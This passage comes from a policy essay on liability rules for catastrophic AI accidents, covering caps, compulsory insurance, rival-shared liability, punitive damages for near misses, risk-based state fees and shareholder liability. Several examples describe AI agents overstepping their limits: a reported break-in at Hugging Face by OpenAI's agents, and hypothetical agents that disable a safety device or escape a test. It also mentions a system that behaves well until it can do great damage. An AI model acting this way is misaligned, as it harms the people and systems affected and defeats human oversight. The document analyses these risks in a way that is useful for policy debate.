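From the New World also warns that a strict law in one state could make the whole country less competitive, especially against China. American courts could make an American developer pay for an accident, but a Chinese developer with no property in the United States could ignore their rulings. If liability helped Chinese companies take the lead, Americans would still face the dangers of advanced AI and would have less say over how companies built it.

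A developer that moved abroad would still face claims from Americans it harmed. Weil concedes that such claims are hard to collect from a company with few American assets, but a developer that wants American customers will usually have some. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

Liability would also be only a small handicap if a major accident is unlikely. If the $500 billion accident had a 0.2% chance of happening in a year and would take all of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, liability would cost the company an average of about $0.5 billion a year. Even at ten times the odds, the average cost would be less than 7% of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing over the next twelve months. Fear of lawsuits could make companies more cautious than these averages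 imply, but a government that wanted to help them could pay for research or computing power directly. It is doubtful that winning the race by tolerating more accidents would improve national security, since many of the victims would be American.

### A subsidy for danger

Opponents argue that a cap is worth more to developers whose work is more dangerous. Suppose two developers each have $200 billion, and a cap limits what each can owe to $10 billion. If one has a 0.01% chance of causing the $500 billion accident in a given year, the cap saves it an average of $19 million a year. If the other has a 1% chance, the cap saves it $1.9 billion. The campaign group NIRS similarly argues that the nuclear cap tempts the owners of ageing plants to take short cuts.

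Regulators can offset this if they know what to require, which is roughly the bargain behind the Price-Anderson Act. Weil thinks that bargain won't work for AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make AI systems safe at every level of capability. In his view, no rule short of banning more powerful models would be enough. He wants developers to have their own money at risk because they are most likely to find better methods. He also argues that the nuclear rules have almost entirely stifled the nuclear industry. If he is right, the nuclear bargain is an odd model for people who want AI to grow quickly.

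Ball doubts that liability does much to prevent extreme accidents, because managers tend to ignore such enormous costs. If so, a cap would do little harm to safety. But it would also do little for investment, because managers who ignore a possible $500 billion bill aren't cancelling projects for fear of it. Insurers and lenders may take the risk more seriously than managers do, and a cap would give them less to worry about.

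A cap would matter most for developers as rich as Google, which could otherwise have to pay for a very large accident. Ordinary liability also gives these developers the strongest reason to be careful.

### A race between developers

Anthropic's prospectus describes an industry whose companies feel unable to slow down alone. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic will slow its frontier work only if the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that safety might not keep up.

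Suppose three more months of testing would cost a developer $3 billion in sales lost to a rival and reduce the chance of the $500 billion accident from 1.5% to 0.5%. For a developer rich enough to pay for the whole accident, testing would save $5 billion in expected damages, so it would do the tests. With liability capped at $10 billion, testing would save it only $0.1 billion, so it would release the model at once.

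Liability can't stop the race by itself. A developer with $200 billion would save only $2 billion by testing for longer, so it would release the model early even without a cap. A careless developer can also hurt its competitors in ways that no court will make it pay for. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident at any AI company could bring a public backlash and new regulation. The prospect of huge profits would drive the race with or without a cap, and there is no direct evidence of how much difference a cap would make.

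### Victims pay while others profit

Suppose the $500 billion accident costs a million households $500,000 each, and the developer has $235 billion and no other debts. Without a cap, each household would get $235,000. With a $10 billion cap, each would get $10,000, and the developer would keep $225 billion for its shareholders.

Shareholders chose to take a risk in return for a share of the profits, and they had plenty of information about it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else. The households did not choose the risk and could have done little to prevent the accident. The reader who replied to Ball made both these points about victims, and added that leaving a loss with the victim is as much a policy choice as moving it to the developer.

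Victims already pay for the damage themselves when they don't sue. Hugging Face had to pay for the clean-up after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

A defender of the cap could reply that the public benefits from AI too, so it should bear some of the cost. That is a reason for taxpayers to help the victims, but not for leaving a million households with the losses when the whole country benefits.

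Some victims could have done more to protect themselves. Carol Tomé, the chief executive of UPS, said at the December conference that she would feel very responsible if something happened to the data her company holds. Courts can often reduce a careless victim's damages, whereas a cap applies equally to careful and careless victims.

### Should liability or regulation come first?

Gabriel Weil has made the fullest case for relying on liability. He starts from the idea of a negative externality, a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders. Frontier developers don't bear all the risk they create, and he thinks the most direct remedy is to make them pay for it.

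A tax is the usual remedy for carbon dioxide, because economists can estimate the harm done by an extra ton but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks that a tax on AI would be guesswork, because nobody can say in advance how much danger a training run adds, but that investigators will often be able to tell which system caused an accident.

Weil and Arnold add that liability requires less agreement than regulation does about how dangerous AI is. People who think the dangers are imaginary should expect liability to cost developers very little, while people who expect disasters should want developers to prepare for them. A regulation imposes its costs immediately, so legislators have to settle how dangerous AI is first.

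Van der Merwe and colleagues think liability should support regulation rather than replace it, and they would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. They point out that causation is hard to prove, that a company can pay only a limited amount, and that cases can take years or decades. Judges also get few chances to clarify the law because most cases settle.

They also worry about developers that misjudge their own models. Suppose five companies build equally dangerous models, and four of them correctly estimate the chance of a disaster at 1%. The fifth puts it at 0.1%, so it expects to pay a tenth as much in damages as the others do and is the most eager to release its model. The prospect of liability doesn't correct this mistake. A regulator can require all five to take the same precautions, whatever their estimates.

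Negligence law can discourage a developer from looking for danger. Suppose its staff suspect that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If they test it and record that it can, victims could use the record to show that the developer knew. If they never test it, victims have to prove that a reasonable developer would have done so. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require such tests or treat them as evidence of care. They could also adopt strict liability for some risks. The developer would then have to pay for an accident whether or not it knew of the danger, so it would have more reason to find out.

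This last suggestion is close to Weil's own position. He argues that negligence rewards only well-established precautions, while strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new ones. He would have legislatures set the rules before an accident, because courts are slow, and would require companies to carry insurance, so that somebody more cautious than an overconfident company has to agree to the risk. Weil and Arnold stress that insurance works only if developers are liable in the first place, because otherwise they have no liability to insure.

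Neither side in this debate supports broad immunity. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it would be unwise to give AI companies anything like the broad protection that websites have for what their users post. They are more open to protection for developers that meet certain standards, but warn that those developers would have less reason to exceed the standards, so safety practices might stop improving while the field is still young. Weil and Arnold say it would be historically unusual to grant such protection in return for little more than publishing information and letting outsiders check a model.

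Most of the remaining disagreement is about accidents that cost more than the developer can pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues would use regulation to prevent them, while Weil would increase the damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A cap would make the problem larger on either view, because developers would have less financial reason to prevent large accidents and regulators would have to prevent more of them.

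### Harm that leaves nobody to sue

A claim for damages needs a victim or heir to bring it, a court to decide it and a defendant with money to pay. If an AI system killed everyone, there would be none of these. The developer would pay nothing under negligence, strict liability or unlimited shareholder liability, so none of those rules would give it a reason to prevent the disaster.

Compulsory insurance would fail for the same reason. An insurer that covered human extinction would never have to pay a claim for it, so it would have no reason to charge more for the risk or to inspect the developer's precautions.

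The developer's owners and staff would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, which gives them a powerful reason to be careful. But they might consider only their own lives and rewards. A founder who accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in return for extraordinary success would impose the same chance on about eight billion other people, which amounts to eight million deaths on average.

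Liability can also fail in disasters that leave many survivors. If an accident killed a million people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the developer would owe $10 trillion, and $235 billion would cover about 2% of it. In a worse disaster, the courts might stop working.

Sometimes nobody has a good claim even though the victims are alive and the courts are working. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps its competitors catch up, and a leading developer then rushes out a dangerous model to stay ahead. The victims might be able to sue that developer but not Meta. Election interference may harm a whole country without giving any one person the right to damages. If a government took over AI development, it could usually refuse to be sued.

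Liability might still reduce the chance of extinction indirectly, if the precautions that prevent ordinary accidents also prevent the worst ones. A cap would then weaken that protection too. But Weil concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent smaller accidents may do much less to prevent the largest. A government has to act against those dangers before the harm occurs, for example by forbidding an experiment or requiring a developer to prove that it is safe.

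## Which rules could make AI developers pay for harm beyond their means?

If Anthropic caused the $500 billion accident, it could pay perhaps $165 billion, and no current law would make anyone else pay the remaining $335 billion. Some proposals would raise more money after an accident, from insurers, rival developers, shareholders or the state. Others would charge developers for taking the risk, and only this kind of payment could discourage them from risking a disaster that nobody survives.

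### Strict liability with a cap and compulsory insurance

Trout would adapt the nuclear rules to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or what the accident involved, such as a biological weapon or a power grid. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, even if it had not been careless. It would also have to carry insurance.

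In the earlier example, a power company's AI agent turned off a safety device and started a fire. If the fire counted as a critical occurrence, residents would only have to show that the agent caused it. Only the developer would be liable, so insurers would have to price a single policy. But the power company would owe the residents nothing, even if the developer had warned it never to give the agent that kind of control. Trout accepts that a model's users can prevent some accidents, but he expects their influence to shrink as models become more autonomous.

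He argues that a cap much above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would only make them do less, but he gives no data or model to support this. In the earlier example based on Shavell's model, a company that could lose $200 billion spent $1.4 billion on safety, and one that could lose $500 billion spent $2.3 billion. The extra $0.9 billion reduced the average harm by $1.5 billion, so the higher limit was worth having.

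Trout could be right if developers run out of useful precautions. If $1.4 billion buys every known safety measure, raising the cap to $500 billion would buy no more. But a developer can nearly always delay release as a further precaution. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that a developer unsure of its model should hold it back for six months if better tools for examining it are on the way.

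Trout might count waiting as doing less rather than taking more care, but doing less can also be a benefit. If the company in the example had $200 billion at stake, it would go ahead with a project that earned $3 billion, even though the expected cost to society would be $3.9 billion. If it had $500 billion at stake, it would drop the project.

Trout wants the cap to be well above what the liable company could pay, so that victims lose nothing because of it. Some developers are now so rich that a $200 billion cap would be too low. Alphabet could pay about $590 billion over ten years, so in a $500 billion accident the cap would save it $300 billion at the victims' expense. The cap would be high enough for a start-up with $1 billion, but the start-up would need $199 billion of insurance, and nobody sells that much.

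### When do insurers make companies safer?

Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer does more to prevent accidents than the cover does to encourage them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tries to work out when this happens. (He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could gain from compulsory insurance, though he reports that it did not fund the article.)

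He starts with the problems that exist before anyone buys insurance. Insurers can't improve on the care companies take if it is already the right amount. They can help more when companies can't pay for the harm they do, neglect safety because they are in a race, or have overconfident founders. Safety research is another problem, because a developer that pays for it can't easily stop rivals from copying the results.

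Whether insurers then do any good depends mostly on the type of policy and who sells it:

- A few large policies work better than many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that insurers pay far more attention to policies above about $100 million.
- The insurer must be exposed to the disaster. If the policy excludes attacks on power grids, the insurer has no reason to prevent them.
- Specialists do better than general insurers, and mutuals (insurers owned by their customers) do best. Most of the well-known successes involve mutuals.
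- A single insurer has more reason to pay for safety research than several competing ones, because a competitor could use the results and undercut it.
- Strict liability works better than negligence. Under negligence an insurer can save money by helping its customers win in court, and researchers have found cyber insurers hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings secret.

The evidence on pollution insurance fits this fairly well. Insurance against small, frequent pollution seems to make companies slightly worse, or only slightly better, at preventing it, while insurance against rare, serious leaks, such as those from underground fuel tanks, seems to reduce the leaks.

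Insurers also have a mixed record of judging rare disasters. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A government study had put it at once in 20,000. The later accident record was closer to the insurers' estimate, but premiums include a charge for uncertainty, so the insurers may have been right partly because they were cautious. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they have thought of it, and that the ruinous losses come from dangers they never considered.

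#### The $20 billion test

Trout concluded that the race between AI developers, their neglect of safety research and their founders' overconfidence mattered more than their inability to pay, which he had expected to be the main problem. He asked whether each developer could survive a bill for $20 billion, which he thinks is about the most liability cover any company can put together. (Weil told AXRP that policies top out at around $10 billion.) The large technology companies easily could. Smaller start-ups probably couldn't, and Anthropic and OpenAI might have to raise more money from investors.

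His figures date from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. At its present valuation of $235 billion, Anthropic would pass the test too. But the test measures how much coverage insurers can sell, not how much damage AI could do.

The test does show how little insurance can add for a rich developer. Suppose the company with $200 billion had to buy another $20 billion of cover, to be used once its own money ran out, and the insurer could observe its precautions. In the example, the chance of an accident would fall from 0.5% to about 0.45%. A start-up with $1 billion would gain far more from the same policy, in proportion to what it owns.

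Trout therefore wants compulsory insurance mainly for the inspections and research that would come with it. He would require it only of the few most advanced developers and only for named catastrophes, with cover of at least about $2 billion. Developers could not insure themselves through a subsidiary, because it would do whatever they wanted. He warns against a broader rule requiring thousands of companies to buy $100 million policies full of exclusions, which would create a lot of paperwork and leave the worst dangers uninsured.

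Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover at 6–10% of the insured amount per year, but would probably refuse to sell more than $500 million. He wants the government to encourage developers to set up a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make insurers form a pool if the developers don't. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, well under 1% of Anthropic's revenue.

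A mutual owned by five competing developers might not inspect them strictly. Its members know the technology better than any outside insurer, but each wants to release its models quickly. Trout himself points out that under negligence law a single insurer could save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low, because courts judge care partly by what other companies do. Strict liability would remove that incentive. Even if the inspections worked well, a $2 billion policy would cover only 0.4% of the $500 billion accident.

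### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making other AI companies pay whatever the company at fault cannot. These companies have far more money than insurers are willing to risk. He bases the idea on American state insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the claims of one that has failed.

Suppose Anthropic pays $165 billion in damages for the accident and runs out of money. Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX would owe the other $335 billion, or about $84 billion each if they split it equally. On the rough estimates given earlier, Google, Meta and OpenAI could pay their shares, and SpaceX would be about $4 billion short. The victims would get nearly all of the $500 billion they were owed, instead of a third.

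This assumes that the accident doesn't hurt the other four companies. If the government responded by banning the most capable models, OpenAI would lose most of its revenue just as it received a bill for $84 billion. Google and Meta could still pay from their advertising income. But if the law made Google cover the others' shares, it alone might end up paying most of what they couldn't.

Friedman would base each company's share of the bill on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. He argues that this would reward safer companies, but these figures measure a developer's size, so one that doubled its safety spending would owe the same share as before. To reward safety, the formula would also have to include something like the results of outside inspections.

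#### Would they watch one another?

In the earlier example of a race, three more months of testing cost a developer $3 billion in lost sales and reduced the chance of the accident by one percentage point. If the developer is Anthropic, testing saves it an average of $1.65 billion in damages (1% of $165 billion), so it releases the model early. Under Friedman's rule, testing would also save each of the other four developers about $0.84 billion, or $3.35 billion in total. They could pay Anthropic $2 billion to keep testing, and all five would be better off.

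But the other four would also pick up some of the $3 billion in sales, so they would have a reason to demand more testing even if Anthropic's model were perfectly safe. Anthropic would therefore have a reason to ignore them. The four also couldn't judge the model without seeing secrets that no competitor wants to share.

An inspector working for all five could keep the secrets and might be more believable. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman expects developers to set up mutual insurance, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite competing with one another. The nuclear industry's inspectors are another encouraging example, but nuclear plants rarely compete as fiercely as AI developers do, and it is doubtful that shared liability made their owners cooperate.

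Developers that meet to discuss safety could also agree to raise prices. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be legal under antitrust law, but he would add an explicit exemption to make sure. A narrow exemption for sharing safety research and test results should do little harm. Agreements to delay new models are a much harder problem, because delay may be the most valuable thing that companies in a race can do for safety, but a cartel would also want it. A regulator could approve each delay, but it would need to understand the models well enough to tell whether the delay was for safety or to limit competition.

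If a start-up with $1 billion caused the accident, the five large developers would owe about $100 billion each. To reduce that risk, they might help new companies with safety testing, or they might lobby to keep them out of the market.

Sharing the bill among developers doesn't have to make the company at fault more careless. In the simplest version of Friedman's proposal, the others pay only after that company has spent everything it has, so it stands to lose as much as it does today. He also considers rescuing a company whose failure would set back safety research, perhaps with a loan from the others. But any developer could claim to be that important, and one that expected a rescue would have less to fear from an accident.

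### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would make developers pay for the risk of those disasters when a smaller accident happens. Courts can already award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter. Under his proposal, these damages would also cover the chance that the accident could have been much worse.

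Suppose a developer releases a model with a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. That is 100 deaths on average, or $1 billion at the roughly $10 million per life that American regulators use. The developer could never pay for a million deaths, so it ignores this cost. The flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident first, such as an agent escaping and damaging a few companies' computers. If a court would award $10 billion in punitive damages for the minor accident, the developer faces an average cost of $1 billion when it decides whether to release the model. This equals the average harm from the disaster, so the developer has the right incentive.

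*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the developer's expected punitive damages fall if it reduces the risk of the uninsurable disaster, but not if it only reduces the damage from minor accidents, unless it eliminates that damage entirely.

The award has to grow as minor accidents become less likely. If the chance of one is 1%, the award must be $100 billion to have the same effect, and if it is 0.1%, $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that his method doesn't work for disasters that are unlikely to give any warning. The most worrying AI system may be one that behaves well until it can do enormous damage, and courts would have no earlier accident to punish.

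The sums also become unpayable once the calculation includes extinction. Weil's example on the podcast adds a 1 in a million chance that the model kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is another 8,000 deaths on average, or $80 billion. If the chance of a minor accident happening first is 10%, the award would have to be $810 billion, of which Anthropic could pay less than a third.

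Developers might also learn to prevent the minor accidents that serve as warnings instead of the disasters themselves. In the online discussion *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger. He proposes making the award depend heavily on how far preventing that kind of minor accident would also prevent the disaster. An agent that escaped from a test would lead to a large award, while a chatbot that gave a customer the wrong refund would not. But somebody has to estimate that connection before any such disaster has happened.

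Juries would have to do it with the help of experts who disagree. Weil says unbiased mistakes don't matter much, because a developer cares about the average award. This is true only if the developer can pay the awards. Suppose the right award is $200 billion, but half of juries award nothing and the other half award $400 billion. A developer with $235 billion would pay an average of about $118 billion.

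American law would also have to change. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far those damages can exceed the victim's loss. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the loss would be acceptable. An award of $10 billion for $100 million of damage would be a hundred times the loss.

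Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that such awards would confuse developers, and that a developer might get more for its money from good lawyers than from safety research. The break-in at Hugging Face also shows that the victim of a near miss may not sue for damages, although the prospect of a multibillion-dollar award might have persuaded Hugging Face to do so. The money would go to the victim of the near miss, so it would not compensate the victims of a later disaster.

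Weil would combine these awards with strict liability and, according to Harvard College (2026), with insurance requirements that increase as models become more dangerous.

### The state as last insurer

Governments already help after disasters, regardless of what the law requires. Trout argues that no government can convincingly promise to abandon the victims or let a vital industry collapse. AI developers therefore get some free protection from taxpayers, and Trout would make developers pay for it.

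*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes layers of coverage similar to those for nuclear power, with private companies paying first and the government paying the rest. In return, the government could demand better security, more openness or a contribution to the cost. The article points out that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit, though the government has not yet had to pay a large claim under it.

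A government promise to cover losses can make people careless if it isn't properly priced. Trout cites evidence that the American government's support for terrorism insurance, for which it charges nothing in advance, encouraged insurers to take more risk than similar programmes in other countries did. Nuclear operators once paid the government fees based on a reactor's maximum power, so running a reactor more safely did not reduce the fee.

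Trout proposes charging developers a fee for each large training run, based on the run's risk. A government agency would estimate how much harm each type of disaster would do. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate in a yearly survey how likely each one was. The fee for a run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would be $1 billion.

Developers would want to give low answers, so Trout would pay people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts answered "1 in 10,000", but the experts had predicted on average that only 15% would, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. The method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, relies on the fact that people who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do. Someone who really believes "1 in 10,000" will therefore expect the group to underestimate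 how many agree, and so has a reason to give that answer. The method works only if most other people answer honestly too. Trout would make sure that independent experts far outnumbered developers, ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and fine anyone who colluded.

The fee could be several times too high or too low even if every expert answered the survey honestly, because the survey can only collect what experts know. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an AI disaster on the scale of extinction at 5%, and a tenth put it at 25% or more.

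The fee would also have to reward precautions. Trout recommends basing it on the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in efficiency. A fee based only on computing power would repeat the mistake he finds in the nuclear fees. The survey would need to cover each developer's safeguards as well as the size of its models, so the experts would need to know what those safeguards were.

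The fee solves the problem of disasters that give no warning, because the developer pays before anything goes wrong. It could also cover extinction, though it would then be a tax, since no government would be left to pay claims. But the two risks in Weil's podcast example would bring the fee for a single run to $81 billion, more than the roughly $70 billion Anthropic has committed to spend on computing over the next twelve months. A government that took a 1 in a million chance of extinction fully into account would effectively ban the run. That may be the right decision, but legislators would probably want to make it openly rather than leave it to a survey.

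Trout would spend the money on safety research, using a formula that adds more public money to projects with more backers. Under the standard version, a project that received $4 million from one developer would get no public money, while a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would get $12 million. The formula suits research that helps everyone, but money spent on research isn't available for victims, so taxpayers would have to pay most of the compensation after a $500 billion accident.

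### Shareholders and controllers of AI companies

The remaining proposals would collect from a developer's shareholders in proportion to their stock (the pro rata rule) or from whoever controlled the developer (LoPucki's controller rule). The results of both rules depend on how each AI company is owned.

#### A company controlled by its founders

Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion when it sold stock to the public. If shareholders owed the missing $335 billion, each would owe about 30 cents per dollar of stock at that price. Someone who had bought 100 shares for $8,300 would lose that money and owe about $2,500 more. In the earlier example of a company worth $50 billion, shareholders owed $9 per dollar of stock. The pro rata rule is much easier for shareholders to bear when investors have valued the company highly.

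The rule might also have little effect on shareholders before an accident. If the accident had a 0.2% chance of happening in a given year, the rule would cost Anthropic's shareholders together an average of $670 million a year, or about 0.06% of the value of their shares. That would hardly scare investors away, but it probably wouldn't lead them to demand much more safety unless they thought the danger was far greater.

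The seven founders own roughly 11% of the company, so together they would owe about $38 billion. Their stock would be worthless after the accident, and they planned to take only about $1.8 billion out of the company when it went public. Most of the money would have to come from outside investors, including Google and other large companies.

The controller rule would work badly here. The founders control Anthropic through an LLC that may own little besides its special voting share, so the rule would have to make the founders themselves liable. They would then owe the whole $335 billion. The $1.8 billion would cover about half of one percent of that, and any other wealth they had could go toward the rest.

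Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and most of his fortune is in Meta shares, so he would have the same problem. Under controller liability, victims could collect more from a founder with other businesses. Trout cited Elon Musk's fortune, which he put at about $374 billion in 2025, as a reason to think xAI could pay for an accident. But limited liability protects that fortune unless Musk chooses to help. Controller liability would let victims claim it, including his Tesla shares, although his stake in SpaceX might have lost most of its value.

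#### A company controlled by a foundation

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's main company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation owned about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Later investments may have reduced both stakes, but suppose they are unchanged. If OpenAI could pay $130 billion towards the accident, $370 billion would remain unpaid.

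Under the controller rule, the foundation would owe all of it. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so it would have little to pay with. A foundation also has no owner who stands to lose a personal fortune, so the threat of bankruptcy might affect its directors less than it would a founder. The directors could be liable themselves if a court decided that they were in control, but few people would then agree to serve.

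The pro rata rule does much better because Microsoft would owe about $100 billion, which it could pay over several years. Under the controller rule, Microsoft would owe nothing unless the victims proved that it had actually controlled OpenAI.

#### A widely held company

Microsoft also develops AI models, and it has no controlling shareholder. If it caused an accident that left $100 billion unpaid, the controller rule might yield nothing, or might ruin a chief executive who could pay only a tiny part of the bill. Under the pro rata rule, funds that together owned 8% of the shares would owe $8 billion. Much of that would come from people saving for retirement, who may not know that they own the stock. Each of them would lose a small amount, much less than a household that the accident had ruined.

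### How the designs compare

A developer could try to avoid any of these rules by moving abroad. The United States could respond by requiring any company that sells models to Americans to buy insurance, pay fees or accept a share of the joint liability. This wouldn't stop a foreign company from publishing a model that anyone can download for free, and a foreign member of a joint scheme might leave the American market instead of paying for a rival's accident. The pro rata rule has an advantage here, because American courts could still reach a developer's American shareholders.

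| Design | Raises care? | Compensates victims? | Survives a $500 billion harm? | Works if developers move abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped strict liability with compulsory insurance (Trout) | Yes, if insurers inspect well; less so for developers richer than the cap | Yes, up to the cap, if the developer and its insurers have the money | No, with a $200 billion cap | Yes, if they need a policy to sell in the United States |
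| Joint liability of rivals (Friedman) | Perhaps, if an independent inspector can see their models | Yes, if the other companies stay solvent | Probably, unless the accident ruins the whole industry | Partly; foreign companies might refuse to pay |
| Punitive damages for near misses (Weil) | Yes, for disasters that give warnings | Only victims of the near miss | No; it adds no money after a disaster | Only if they keep assets within reach |
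| State insurance with a risk-based fee (Trout) | Yes, if the fee rewards precautions | Yes | Yes, mostly with taxpayers' money | Only if the fee covers models trained abroad |
| Pro rata shareholder liability | A little, through the share price | Yes, but slowly | Mostly, for highly valued companies | Yes, for American shareholders |
| Controller liability | Yes, for controllers with other wealth | Usually very little | No | Only if the controller has assets within reach |
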